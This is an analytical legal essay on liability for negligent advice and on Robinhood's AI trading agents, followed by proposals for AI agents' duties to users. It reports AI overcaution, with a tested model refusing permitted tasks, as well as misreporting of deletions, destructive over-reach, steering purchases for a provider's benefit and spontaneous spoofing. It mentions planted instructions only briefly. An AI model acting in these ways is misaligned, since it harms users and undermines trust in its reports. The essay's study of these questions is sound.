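In Hoffmann's best-known illustration, quoted in *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations*, a mountaineer asks a doctor about a weak knee. The doctor carelessly says the knee is fit, and the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled. He is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with the knee. The doctor is not liable, because the accident would still have happened if the knee had been sound.

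*Platform Home Loans Ltd v Oyston Shipways Ltd and others*, a later House of Lords decision reported in Estates Gazette, records that an Australian federal judge had refused to follow SAAMCO. It also records an argument against the SAAMCO limit on damages that lenders had made earlier in that litigation. They argued that a borrower who can borrow more against an inflated valuation also owes more interest and is more likely to default, so the harm may be greater than the missing security. Lord Hobhouse accepted that the loss may not match the overvaluation exactly, but described the limit as a legal rule that courts apply "in a robust way", without a detailed inquiry into causes.

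### From labels to purposes

The damages a professional owed came to depend heavily on whether they had given "information" or "advice". In *Aneco Reinsurance Underwriting Limited v Johnson and Higgins Limited* (2001), a broker failed to arrange $11 million of effective protection for a company that insured other insurers. The company lost $35 million. The House of Lords made the broker pay all of it, although the company would have lost about two-thirds of that amount even if the protection had worked.

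According to Insurance Times, the majority thought the broker had taken on a duty to report the market's view of the risk, and that the company would have stayed out if it had known that view. Lord Millett read the facts differently and dissented. The Supreme Court later limited the decision to its facts.

The client bore the loss in the UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another (Respondents) v Hughes-Holland (in substitution for Gabriel) (Appellant)* (2017). Gabriel, a semi-retired businessman, lent money to a friend who wanted £200,000 in connection with developing a disused heating tower. His solicitors had wrongly confirmed one of his assumptions about the deal. Penningtons' *Line of duty* reports that he recovered nothing, because his whole loss came from his own commercial misjudgments and the solicitors were not responsible for his decision to lend.

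The UK Supreme Court reworked the test in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The society sold lifetime mortgages at fixed rates and used interest rate swaps to protect itself against changes in its borrowing costs. It paid a fixed rate under the swaps and received a variable one, so the swaps lost value when interest rates fell after 2008.

Grant Thornton, the society's auditor, had carelessly told it that it could use "hedge accounting", which hid the swaps' swings in value. When the firm discovered its mistake in 2013, the corrected accounts showed that the society had too little capital to satisfy its regulator. The society closed the swaps early, at a cost of more than £32 million.

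The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that the auditor did not have to pay for this loss, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It told judges to ask what risk the duty was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had wanted to know whether it could run this business within the capital rules, and it lost the money because it could not. Hoffmann's question of whether the loss would have happened if the information had been right is now only a cross-check.

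A companion case shows that the limit still applies. A doctor wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the haemophilia gene, and her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not of the autism, because the woman had not asked about that risk.

The purpose test gives sensible results for the options order. Suppose the broker tells the customer that the options last six months when they last only one. If the share price jumps in the third month, the mistake caused the customer's loss. If the price never moves, six-month options would also have expired worthless, and the broker should not have to pay.

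The result is different when the broker fails to warn the customer about the main danger. The purpose of warning customers that they could lose everything is to let them decide whether to take that risk. If the broker had a duty to give that warning, the whole $200,000 is probably the kind of loss the duty covers.

### Proving that a warning would have worked

The customer must still show that the broker's silence made a difference. A court compares what happened with what would have happened if the broker had done its duty, and it often has to guess at the latter.

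The answer can affect the amount of damages as well as who wins. In the worked example, the lender would not have lent if it had known the true value. If the lender had instead always lent 70% of a property's value, and the borrower would have accepted 56 (70% of the true value of 80), it would still have lost 16 when the property sold for 40. The careless valuation therefore increased its loss from 16 to 30, so the valuer pays 14.

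In *Platform Home Loans*, a lender advanced £1.05 million on two careless valuations of £1.5 million. Estates Gazette reports that the house was worth £1 million, on which the lender would have offered at most £700,000. The judge had to decide what both the lender and the borrower, who was not a party to the case, would have done. He found that the borrower would have turned down such an offer, so there would have been no loan.

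Hindsight makes warnings even harder to assess, so the best evidence again comes from before the loss, such as Kwiatkowski's refusal to sell in January.

English courts usually treat how a customer would have reacted to a warning as a yes-or-no question. A customer who would probably have heeded the warning recovers in full, and one who probably would not have gets nothing. This approach works tolerably when one customer is affected but badly when a firm fails to warn thousands.

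Suppose 1,000 customers each lose £10,000, and a warning would have stopped 30% of them. The firm's silence caused £3 million of the losses, but if no customer can show that they were in the 30%, the firm pays nothing. If the proportion were 60%, the firm might have to pay all £10 million, though its silence caused only £6 million of the losses.

Courts could reduce the first problem by making the silent agent prove that a warning would have been useless, much as Lord Justice Atkin did with Keppel's estate agents. This seems fair where the agent clearly had a duty to warn, because the agent's breach is why nobody knows how the customer would have reacted. But shifting the burden of proof would make the second problem worse. A regulator that can look at all the customers together is better placed to deal with both problems.

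### Sharing the loss

Both sides are often careless. English law once barred claimants from recovering any damages if their own fault had contributed to the harm. Since the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, judges have been able to reduce the damages instead.

The lender in *Platform Home Loans* had been careless in two ways. It lent a high proportion of the value of an expensive house without seriously checking the borrower's ability to pay, and it overlooked that he had left the purchase price blank on the application form. He had paid £375,000 for the house only two years earlier, when it was dilapidated. The judge put the lender's share of the blame at 20%.

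The lender's loss was £611,748, and the valuers had overvalued the house by £500,000. The judges disagreed about which reduction comes first:

- Taking 20% off the whole loss leaves £489,398. This is below the £500,000 limit, so the lender gets all of it.
- Applying the limit first gives £500,000, and taking off 20% leaves £400,000.

Four of the five Law Lords chose the first method. Lord Cooke dissented because the valuers had never been liable for the last £111,748, so in his view there was no liability for that sum to share. His reading of the Act is neater, but it risks reducing the lender's damages twice for the same mistake. Lending too much helped expose the lender to the falling market, and the SAAMCO limit already leaves part of the loss from that fall with the lender.

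In the worked example, the majority's method can make the lender's fault irrelevant. Taking 20% off the loss of 30 leaves 24, so the valuer still pays the maximum of 20. The lender's share of the blame must exceed one-third before it reduces the award.

Manchester Building Society lost half its damages because it had been too ambitious and had bought swaps that did not match its mortgages. New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) reports the auditor's liability as £13.4 million.

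Such percentages are rough. Hobhouse complained that the trial judge in *Platform* had called a 70% loan incautious without saying what percentage would have been prudent. If the prudent figure was two-thirds, the lender had advanced only about £50,000 too much, and the court could have calculated the resulting loss.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

Economists of law would put the loss in all these cases on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Lawyers associate the idea with Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge. Douglas (1929) had earlier described how judgments against businesses become "cost items" that managers must pay. A manager who expects to pay for a kind of accident will spend money to prevent it as long as prevention costs less.

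The test explains *Adamson* well. Jarvis could easily find out whether he owned the cattle, while Adamson would have had to investigate. Adamson, unlike the true owner, could ask questions before the sale. The test also fits *SAAMCO*. Neither side could stop the market from falling, but the lender could protect itself by lending less, and the valuer did not control the size of the loan.

Comparing costs also supports a duty to warn beginners. Suppose a warning costs a broker $5 per customer, and one beginner in 100 cancels the order and avoids an average loss of $2,000. The warning prevents an average of $20 in losses per customer. The customers could have read up on options themselves, but an hour of each customer's time is worth far more than $5.

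Customers who understand the risk can easily avoid the loss by not placing the order. But someone who doesn't know that options can expire worthless has no reason to hold back, and a one-sentence warning from the broker is the easiest way to protect them.

The test works less well once the customer has understood the warning, because a bet, unlike an accident, offers a chance of winning that the customer may think is worth the price. If the broker had to cover the losses on the options order, the customer would have a 10% chance of gaining $800,000 and no chance of losing anything. On average, the customer would gain $80,000 and the broker would lose $180,000. Customers would keep placing such orders, and brokers would stop accepting them.

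Courts do not apply the test consistently. Barclays could probably have spotted the pattern of a fraud more easily than Philipp could, yet the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had to carry out her payment order. Regulators are better placed to apply the test. They can also split a loss so that more than one firm has a reason to act, as the UK scheme does between sending and receiving banks.

The economic argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should have to warn than for deciding who should pay after every bad outcome. If an agent could easily give a warning that the customer probably needs but withholds it, the agent is at fault and should bear the loss the warning would have prevented. Once the customer has heard and understood the warning, the customer is the one who can most easily prevent the loss. Dalley's principle also places the loss on the customer, who would have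 kept any gain.

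## Robinhood's AI trading agents

Robinhood, a US online broker, now lets AI agents place its customers' orders, and its warnings may reach only the software. Making customers bear a loss because they heard and understood a warning assumes that a person received it.

### Two ways to trade through an AI agent

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading system. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems take actions in other companies' software. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok can all connect this way. The agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate "agentic" account. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A companion product lets an agent shop with a virtual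 credit card, within a spending limit the customer sets.

The second product, Robinhood Agents, is built into Robinhood's own app and needs no technical set-up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers were to have access from the last week of September. They can choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and can limit how much the AI agent trades at a time.

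At the September launch, Robinhood (2026) said that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts since May. Finder, a financial comparison site, cites later company figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Those customers make up under 1% of Robinhood's total and average about $8,000 each in trades.

Roberts also reports that AI agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. These can hardly all be trades, because 30 million trades averaging only $55 would total $1.65 billion in a day, about as much as Finder reports for the whole period. The count presumably includes requests for prices and account data.

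At first, connected AI agents could buy only shares, but Finder reports that they can now also buy simple options and cryptocurrency. The agent trades from a separate account, which protects only the money the customer leaves outside it. A customer whom Robinhood has approved for options could move $200,000 of household savings into that account and tell the agent to spend it on options that expire in a month.

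### From an instruction to a trade

In the demonstration that Roberts saw, one instruction was "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools a connected AI agent can use. With them, and an invented share price of $16, the order might proceed like this:

1. The AI agent looks up Ford's ticker symbol and current price.
2. It calculates that $200 buys 12.5 shares and checks whether Robinhood allows customers to buy half a share.
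3. It checks that the agentic account holds at least $200.
4. It sends the order to a tool that simulates the trade and returns any pre-trade warnings.
5. If the customer has to approve trades, it shows the customer the order and waits.
6. It places the order. The customer gets a notification, and the trade appears in the account's activity feed.

Robinhood has separate tools for simulating an order and placing it, and nothing in its list of tools requires an AI agent to simulate an order before placing it.

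Whether the fifth step happens depends on the product and settings. Robinhood says on its product page that its in-app AI agents ask for approval by default. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for connected AI agents and that some customers do not yet have them. A customer who has turned approvals off, or never had them, may learn of a trade only from the notification.

Robinhood also plans "Loops", which would let an AI agent check the market every morning or trade through the night. Roberts described them as part of the September launch, but the product page later listed them as "coming soon".

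### What the customer accepts

Under Robinhood's terms for connected AI agents, the customer authorises the agent to trade, takes responsibility for monitoring it and bears the risk of its orders.

The terms for the in-app product are harder to determine. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agreement for AI agents, although Robinhood had revised its main customer agreement the day after the launch. The most detailed terms it has put online are in the *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested the product before its release. Customers' terms may differ, but the agreement shows how Robinhood's lawyers approached the product.

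| | Customer's own AI agent | In-app AI agent, employee test version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robinhood's role | Provides the account, but does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the AI agent | Provides the account, tools and interface, while another company's model writes the responses |
| Quality of the output | No guarantee that it is accurate, complete or suitable | No guarantee, and the output is not advice or a recommendation |
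| Who decides | The customer makes all investment decisions | The user directs the strategy and judges whether it is suitable |
| Losses | The customer assumes all risk for the orders | Robinhood excludes indirect damages, among which it lists investment losses |
| Information the user never sees | No specific term | Robinhood excludes liability as far as the law allows |

Both sets of terms state that an AI agent may misinterpret an instruction. Suppose a customer asks for $200 of Ford shares and the AI agent buys $2,000 worth. A human agent who did this would have exceeded their authority and would normally bear any loss, but under Robinhood's terms for connected AI agents, the customer bears it. Robinhood says its support staff can compare the request with what the AI agent did and help resolve a dispute, but it does not promise a refund.

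The page advertising the in-app product carries the disclaimers Robinhood wrote for third-party AI agents, but they don't fit the in-app product well. Robinhood may have no control over a program a customer brings from elsewhere, but it decides which models its own app offers and which tools they can use. In the test version, it also logged every prompt and response.

Under the *AI Agent Agreement*, an automated task can run as often as once a minute, and the user must monitor it. The US stock market is open for six and a half hours a day, so one task could run 390 times in a day. Few people would use automation if they had to check all 390 results. Switching the task off prevents new orders but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

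Under one term of the agreement, testers accepted that with automated trading they might not see some information, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law", and that this would give them no claim. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act limits this term's effect by voiding any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. The agreement also preserves testers' rights as customers. But, like a hedge clause, the term may still deter testers from bringing claims.

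### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins. They had seen only the first product, since Robinhood launched its own AI agents three months later. The letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026) quotes disclaimers that match Robinhood's and lists 13 questions for the SEC to answer by 31 July.

The members asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies or given any broker formal approval. They also asked whether it requires safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approvals. Other questions were about whether it had studied the risk that similar AI agents would all buy or sell at once, or would act on false information or on instructions planted in material they read.

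Four questions deal with responsibility. The members asked what liability AI developers bear and when a developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. They asked whether AI agents, or the companies that control them, must act in users' best interests. They also asked whether a customer's use of a third-party AI agent reduces the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers.

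The SEC had published no reply by 13 August, according to the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026). No later reply appears to be public, nor does any action by the SEC, FINRA or a state regulator against these products. This public silence is weak evidence of what regulators think, because the seven members belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters privately.

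FINRA's 2026 oversight report identified AI agents that act without human checks as a risk its member firms should manage, according to Finder. In a speech in May, Atkins said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. According to the blog post, this principle is clear when a broker supplies the AI agent, but not when the customer connects someone else's. By that reasoning, Robinhood moved from the unclear case to the clear one when it launched its own product in September.

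### Who is making a recommendation?

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting AI agents to be financial advice. Robinhood compares an AI agent's suggestion to one a customer might get from the internet or a friend. If that is right, Regulation Best Interest does not apply, because the broker has made no recommendation.

It is right for the Ford order. The customer chose the share and the amount, so Robinhood's position is much like that of Bear Stearns when it placed Kwiatkowski's currency trades.

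But Robinhood also suggests asking an AI agent to read industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. In that case, the customer chooses only a theme. If the agent replies with a list of shares and amounts based on what the customer already owns, that list is very close to a personal recommendation. Under the 2001 guidance from FINRA's predecessor, it would be a recommendation if it came from a broker.

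If the customer brought the AI agent from elsewhere, it is difficult to attribute the suggestion to Robinhood, which did not choose the software and may see only the resulting order. The agent's provider might be giving investment advice instead. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell raise this possibility in a LexBlog post but say it is unclear whether the law would treat the developer, the platform or the firm licensing the software as the adviser. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot will argue that it is not in the business of advising on investments.

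The comparison with a friend is much less convincing for the in-app product, because Robinhood, unlike a friend, runs the customer's brokerage account and supplies the button that places the trade. Regulators in Australia and the US already hold firms responsible for the advice their robo-advisers give.

A tailored suggestion from the in-app AI agent is probably a recommendation by Robinhood, though no court or regulator appears to have decided the point. Robinhood could reply that a robo-adviser's staff decide in advance which answers lead to which portfolio, whereas nobody at Robinhood decides what a language model will suggest. That difference is real, but it calls for closer supervision and does not reduce Robinhood's responsibility, because Robinhood chose to put a model whose suggestions it cannot predict into its app and connect it to customers' money.

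### Does a customer who sets only a goal control each trade?

Robinhood classes the agentic account as "self-directed". In *De Kwiatkowski*, the broker's duties were narrow because the customer decided every trade. Whether a customer who uses an AI agent also decides every trade depends on the instruction they give it.

Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. If that happens on eight days in a month, the AI agent spends $800. The customer has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, so this is an ordinary standing order even if the customer is asleep when it runs.

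Standing orders can still go wrong. If a company admits fraud, a human agent should stop buying its stock, but an AI agent that checks only the price would keep buying.

When the agent runs the AI-supplier portfolio with approvals turned off, the customer controls much less. The agent picks the companies, the amounts and the timing. The customer can disconnect the agent, but that does not mean the customer chose the trades, just as being able to dismiss a human manager who has discretion does not mean a client chose the manager's trades.

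Robinhood's AI trading agents fall between two of its other services in how much control the customer keeps. Under the *Cortex Agreement*, Robinhood's earlier AI assistant could fill in an order, but the customer had to review it and tap a button before the trade went ahead. The *RAM Advisory Agreement* covers a service in which a registered investment adviser manages the customer's account. If a customer gives an AI agent a broad goal and turns approvals off, the result resembles the managed service, but the employee test terms leave the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the strategy is suitable.

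Courts look at how a relationship works in practice, so the label "self-directed" will not determine how they treat it. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account cannot use brokers' usual exemption from the Investment Advisers Act. A regulator could apply that reasoning to the in-app product if it treats the AI agent's choices as Robinhood's.

The best counterargument is that the AI agent is the customer's tool. Someone who writes a trading program and runs it on their own account remains in charge, even if they cannot predict every trade. This argument fits the technically skilled customers who used the first product, especially those who tested a strategy before funding it, but it is much weaker for a beginner who picks a model from a menu and types "grow my savings".

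Turning on approvals helps only if the customer considers each trade. A person who approves 30 orders in a minute has probably not considered any of them, even though the record shows 30 approvals.

The lack of a human decision also makes legal responsibility harder to establish when the trading harms other people. American law bans spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. One question raised on LexBlog is who had that intent if an AI agent adopts the pattern by itself. Robinhood's test agreement made the user responsible for manipulative trading "regardless of whether you intended it". A contract can determine whether Robinhood or the user pays the resulting costs, but it cannot prove that the user had the intent the law requires.

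### Warnings that only the software receives

Robinhood's order tool returns its pre-trade warnings to the AI agent. The in-app version seems to work similarly, because the *AI Agent Agreement* lists the results and alerts from simulated orders among the data Robinhood sends to the company that runs the model. If approvals are on, the AI agent may repeat the warning to the customer, shorten it or leave it out. If approvals are off, the agent may place the order without anyone having read the warning.

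Robinhood might argue that it warned the customer by warning the AI agent. It could often make that argument if the agent were human. Under section 5.03 of the third Restatement, the law treats a principal as having notice of facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. The rule applies to the principal's dealings with third parties. It has exceptions for an agent who is acting against the principal's interests and for an agent who owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

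Suppose a customer employs an assistant to place trades. The broker tells the assistant that an option expires on Friday, and the assistant forgets to tell the customer. If the customer later sues the broker for failing to mention the date, the law treats the customer as having known it. Without this rule, people could avoid inconvenient knowledge by dealing through others. The customer can still sue the assistant, who had a duty to pass on the date.

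Section 5.03 does not apply directly to an AI agent, because software cannot legally be an agent. A court could extend the rule by analogy, since the customer chose to trade through software and perhaps turned approvals off. Automation would also be pointless if the broker had to contact the customer about every alert.

But the analogy leaves out the second half of the rule, which gives the customer a claim against the assistant in place of the one lost against the broker. An AI agent owes no duties and has no money, so the customer would lose the claim against the broker and get nothing in return.

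The company that provides the AI agent can itself be a legal agent. If a court held that the provider had agreed to act for the customer, section 5.03 could apply to warnings that reached the provider's systems. The customer could then sue the provider for not passing them on, unless the provider's terms excluded the claim.

This would not help Robinhood with its in-app product, because Robinhood is both the provider and the broker. Section 5.03 concerns dealings with third parties. An agent that fails to tell its principal something cannot rely on that failure to show that the principal knew.

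If a warning to the software counts as a warning to the customer, Robinhood would probably also have to accept that what the customer tells the software counts as information given to Robinhood. The test version kept a memory of earlier conversations, partly on Robinhood's own systems. A customer who types "this is all the money we have" has given the broker a fact that should affect any recommendation it makes.

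Robinhood relies on contract terms instead of section 5.03. Under the test agreement, a notice counts as received when Robinhood sends or posts it, "whether or not you actually access it". That is reasonable for routine information, since people who turn approvals off do not want a message about every price change. It is much less reasonable for a warning that an order could wipe out the account within a month. Software cannot accept that risk for the customer unless the customer has already considered and accepted it.

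Robinhood already notifies customers' phones after each trade, so it could send the most serious warnings there before the trade and wait for an answer. The delay would sometimes make an overnight trader miss a good price, but a customer who had just committed the household savings would have a chance to stop the order.

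## Proposals for AI agents' duties to their users

Robinhood's terms leave the customer with most of the losses an AI agent causes. Legal scholars, researchers at Stanford and a US senator have proposed that the companies behind AI agents owe their users more. They are mainly worried about companies that secretly profit at a user's expense, and give less attention to users who give clear orders that will probably lose their own money.

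### Why the duty has to fall on a company

A duty is of little use to a customer who cannot hold anyone liable for breaching it. An AI agent owns nothing, and no court can fine or imprison it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the third Restatement that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment limits that statement to "at present", which leaves room for change, and Kolt cites scholars on both sides. Kolt suggests that one way to reconcile them is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows as software becomes more autonomous.

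Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law is least useful at that point. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does outside its authority, so an injured person has to sue the agent, which isn't possible if the agent is a program.

Some scholars propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs" that would refuse illegal orders even from their own users. Training agents to do this could be a good idea, but it would not compensate anyone for losses. It also would not affect a user's order to spend savings on options, because that order is legal.

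The duty therefore has to fall on a company. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would place it on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the AI agent to users. They doubt that courts will impose it under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions, because users do not have that kind of control over these companies. They treat agency law as a template for new legislation.

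Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already impose fiduciary duties on companies that offer AI systems. Marks relies on general fiduciary law, which judges have long extended to new relationships based on the facts of each case. The relevant facts would include how a company markets and designs its AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how far users rely on it. An app sold as "your personal money manager" would be more likely to create a duty than a general chatbot that someone asks about shares. The company would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on, and could not disclaim these duties in standard terms.

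This resembles how New York's highest court treated Voss's insurance broker, who may have become an adviser by calculating a figure and assuring her that it was enough. It shares the drawback that a company may not know its duties until it has lost a case. Legislation would be clearer, but Marks's approach does not require Congress to act.

### Hidden influences on an AI agent

Even if a company owes the duty, it may be hard to tell which company. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law has no good way to deal with the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Lee calls them "shadow principals" with extensive but hidden influence over software that appears to act for the user. Lee would adapt agency law to these companies while keeping its basic tools. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr,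 2025) used the same phrase a few months earlier for a group that includes platforms and advertisers.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn that it was available for $25 less. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

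In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues criticize the comparison with human agents more broadly. They argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that runs it, the app's developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents cannot perform an agent's duties, citing one that reset a whole mail server to delete a single email and another that told a researcher it had deleted names that were still in its working memory. AI agents miss instructions, particularly in long tasks, and can take orders from an impostor. The threat of liability does not deter software, and when something goes wrong it may be impossible to tell which company caused it.

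Several of the studies they cite tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the evidence on reliability is partly out of date. Unreliable software is also a poor reason to excuse the company that sells it. The point about many influences is more lasting, but similar situations already exist in law. A broker's employee follows the firm's policies and uses other companies' software, and the firm still answers to the customer. Australian law makes the firm behind a robo-adviser responsible even if it bought the algorithm. An earlier version of the same paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, discussed an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books. It similarly concluded that the only plausible arrangement was for LitAI to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for the software. LitAI could then try to recover its losses from its suppliers.

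### What agency law can contribute

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens", a source of questions and principles, without claiming that it applies directly. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, the questions under agency law are whether the AI agent has authority to use any lawful method, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it may hand some of the work to another AI agent. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of disciplining human agents will work, because pay does not motivate software as it does people, supervisors cannot follow thousands of rapid decisions, and penalties do not deter a program. Kolt therefore wants more information about how companies build and operate AI agents, and rules that divide liability among developers, operators and users.

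Riedl and Desai apply agency law to the training of AI models. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an AI agent that bought the $450 item could appear to meet all three aims. Riedl and Desai would therefore add loyalty to the user, as well as disclosure, so that a shop or restaurant knows whom the AI agent represents.

They describe loyalty as maximising the benefit to the principal "above all else", which goes too far if "benefit" means financial gain. Under that definition, a loyal AI agent might refuse the options order or buy something safer without telling the principal. Agency law requires loyalty to the principal's present wishes, even unwise ones.

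### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from June, would write duties for AI agents into federal law. Its main purpose is to increase competition between online services. Users could appoint an AI agent to manage their purchases and accounts on large platforms, and the platforms would have to give the agent access. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

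In return, AI agents would be subject to what Senator Warner's office, in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". They would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that users could see. They also could not manage a user's accounts or purchases in any way that:

- benefits the AI agent to the user's detriment
- will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user
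- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend their entire $20,000 in savings on options that expire in a month. Placing the order will probably harm the user, but buying a safe fund instead would depart from the user's directions. The draft separately bans harming the user and departing from the user's directions, and it makes no exception for harm the user orders.

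The AI agent could comply with both bans by doing nothing, because they cover only how it accesses or manages the account. It would still have to tell the user, since a prudent person would not silently drop an order. Read literally, the draft therefore requires the AI agent to refuse, which is the opposite of an agent's ordinary duty to obey.

A provider could dispute this reading by arguing that the options might pay off, so it is not certain that a loss "will result" from the order. It could also argue that losing money on a risk the user knowingly took is not "harm". The second argument makes sense, because otherwise an AI agent could hardly buy any shares. But under the draft, no contract or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the duties. Typing "I know I could lose everything" is a form of consent, so the FTC might decide that it makes no difference.

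The UK regulator's guidance on the Consumer Duty avoids this problem with an exception for investment losses when the firm reasonably believes the customer understood and accepted the risk. A similar exception would fix the American draft. Congress could add it, or the FTC might do so in the regulations it would have to write within a year of enactment.

The draft would cover only AI agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would leave out some agents that handle money. Robinhood, for example, is below the threshold, with about 29 million. The draft also treats people who run their own AI agents as providers, so they would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to stop their own software from harming them. They could not waive this second duty.

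The FTC would enforce the duties. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its AI agents comply, and would be responsible for a pattern of violations. The draft gives users no right to sue, so a user who lost $20,000 could complain to the FTC but would have no claim for the money under the Act. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with an uncertain future, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

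### Stanford's proposal for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower law. It would apply only when an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority, and at first only in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have four main obligations:

1. **Disclosure.** They would have to reveal referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the AI agent.
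2. **No steering.** They could not push users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. **Limits on data.** They could use what the AI agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
4. **Consent.** They would need the user's active agreement before certain high-stakes actions, including some financial ones.

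The first two would deal with the $450 purchase. They would not help the user who orders the options, because the AI agent's provider has no hidden interest in the trade.

The consent rule comes closer, but this user has already asked for the trade and would probably press "confirm" too. The brief does not specify what the company must explain before it asks. Consent would protect the user better if the company told the user, when asking, that all $20,000 could be gone in a month.

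The paper argues that private lawsuits would probably not be enough to enforce these duties, because users usually cannot see that an AI agent has steered them and each loses too little to justify suing. It therefore proposes that companies report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious, harmful departures from a user's instructions. A loss on options would be easier to notice and large enough to sue over. But if the AI agent did exactly what the user ordered, the user would still need to show that the company had a duty to warn.

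### Writing the duties into a contract and testing them

A company can accept duties to its users without waiting for a new law. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) proposes that providers promise specific behaviour that others can check. For example, a provider might promise not to let a sales commission influence a recommendation without telling the user.

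In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted duties of this kind. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's agent for limited purposes, because this helps keep clients' information legally privileged. Companies can evidently accept such duties when their customers insist on them.

Greenwood then tested whether a model would keep to a contract of this kind, using 47 invented requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a list of duties and a file setting out what the user had authorised. The file listed Apple and Amazon as approved sellers, for instance, and set a limit of $200 per purchase. Simple automated rules checked, for example, whether the model asked for confirmation before buying. A larger model, GPT-4o,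 compared each answer with a description of what a good agent would do.

| Check | Consumer requests | Business requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Kept sellers' payments from influencing the answer, where this arose | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Met the overall standard, as judged by GPT-4o | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 7 of 7 |

In one successful case, a user asked for AirPods from Amazon at $179. The model noted that the price and seller were within its authority and asked whether to go ahead.

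Greenwood attributes all seven consumer failures to the model being too cautious and declining tasks within its authority. It would not look up the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant to a hungry user, because it treated limits on what it could buy as limits on what it could discuss.

The marking is debatable in at least one case. A user asked for a credit report on "John Doe" to give to a bank, and the model lost marks for refusing. A careful human agent would at least have asked whether John Doe had agreed.

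These results are only a rough guide to current AI agents, because the model is old, each test covers a single exchange, and the scenarios are not a random sample of real requests. Even with a random sample, 33 passes out of 40 would be consistent with a true pass rate from about 68% to 91%. But the failures point to a problem for developers, because a long list of duties can make a model too cautious to do its job.

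None of the eight cases that Greenwood discusses in detail involves a clear, lawful order likely to ruin the user. Testing how an AI agent handles such an order would need two versions of the options order, one from a novice who does not know that options can expire worthless and one from an experienced trader who has just explained the risk. A good agent would warn the novice and place the trader's order without a lecture.

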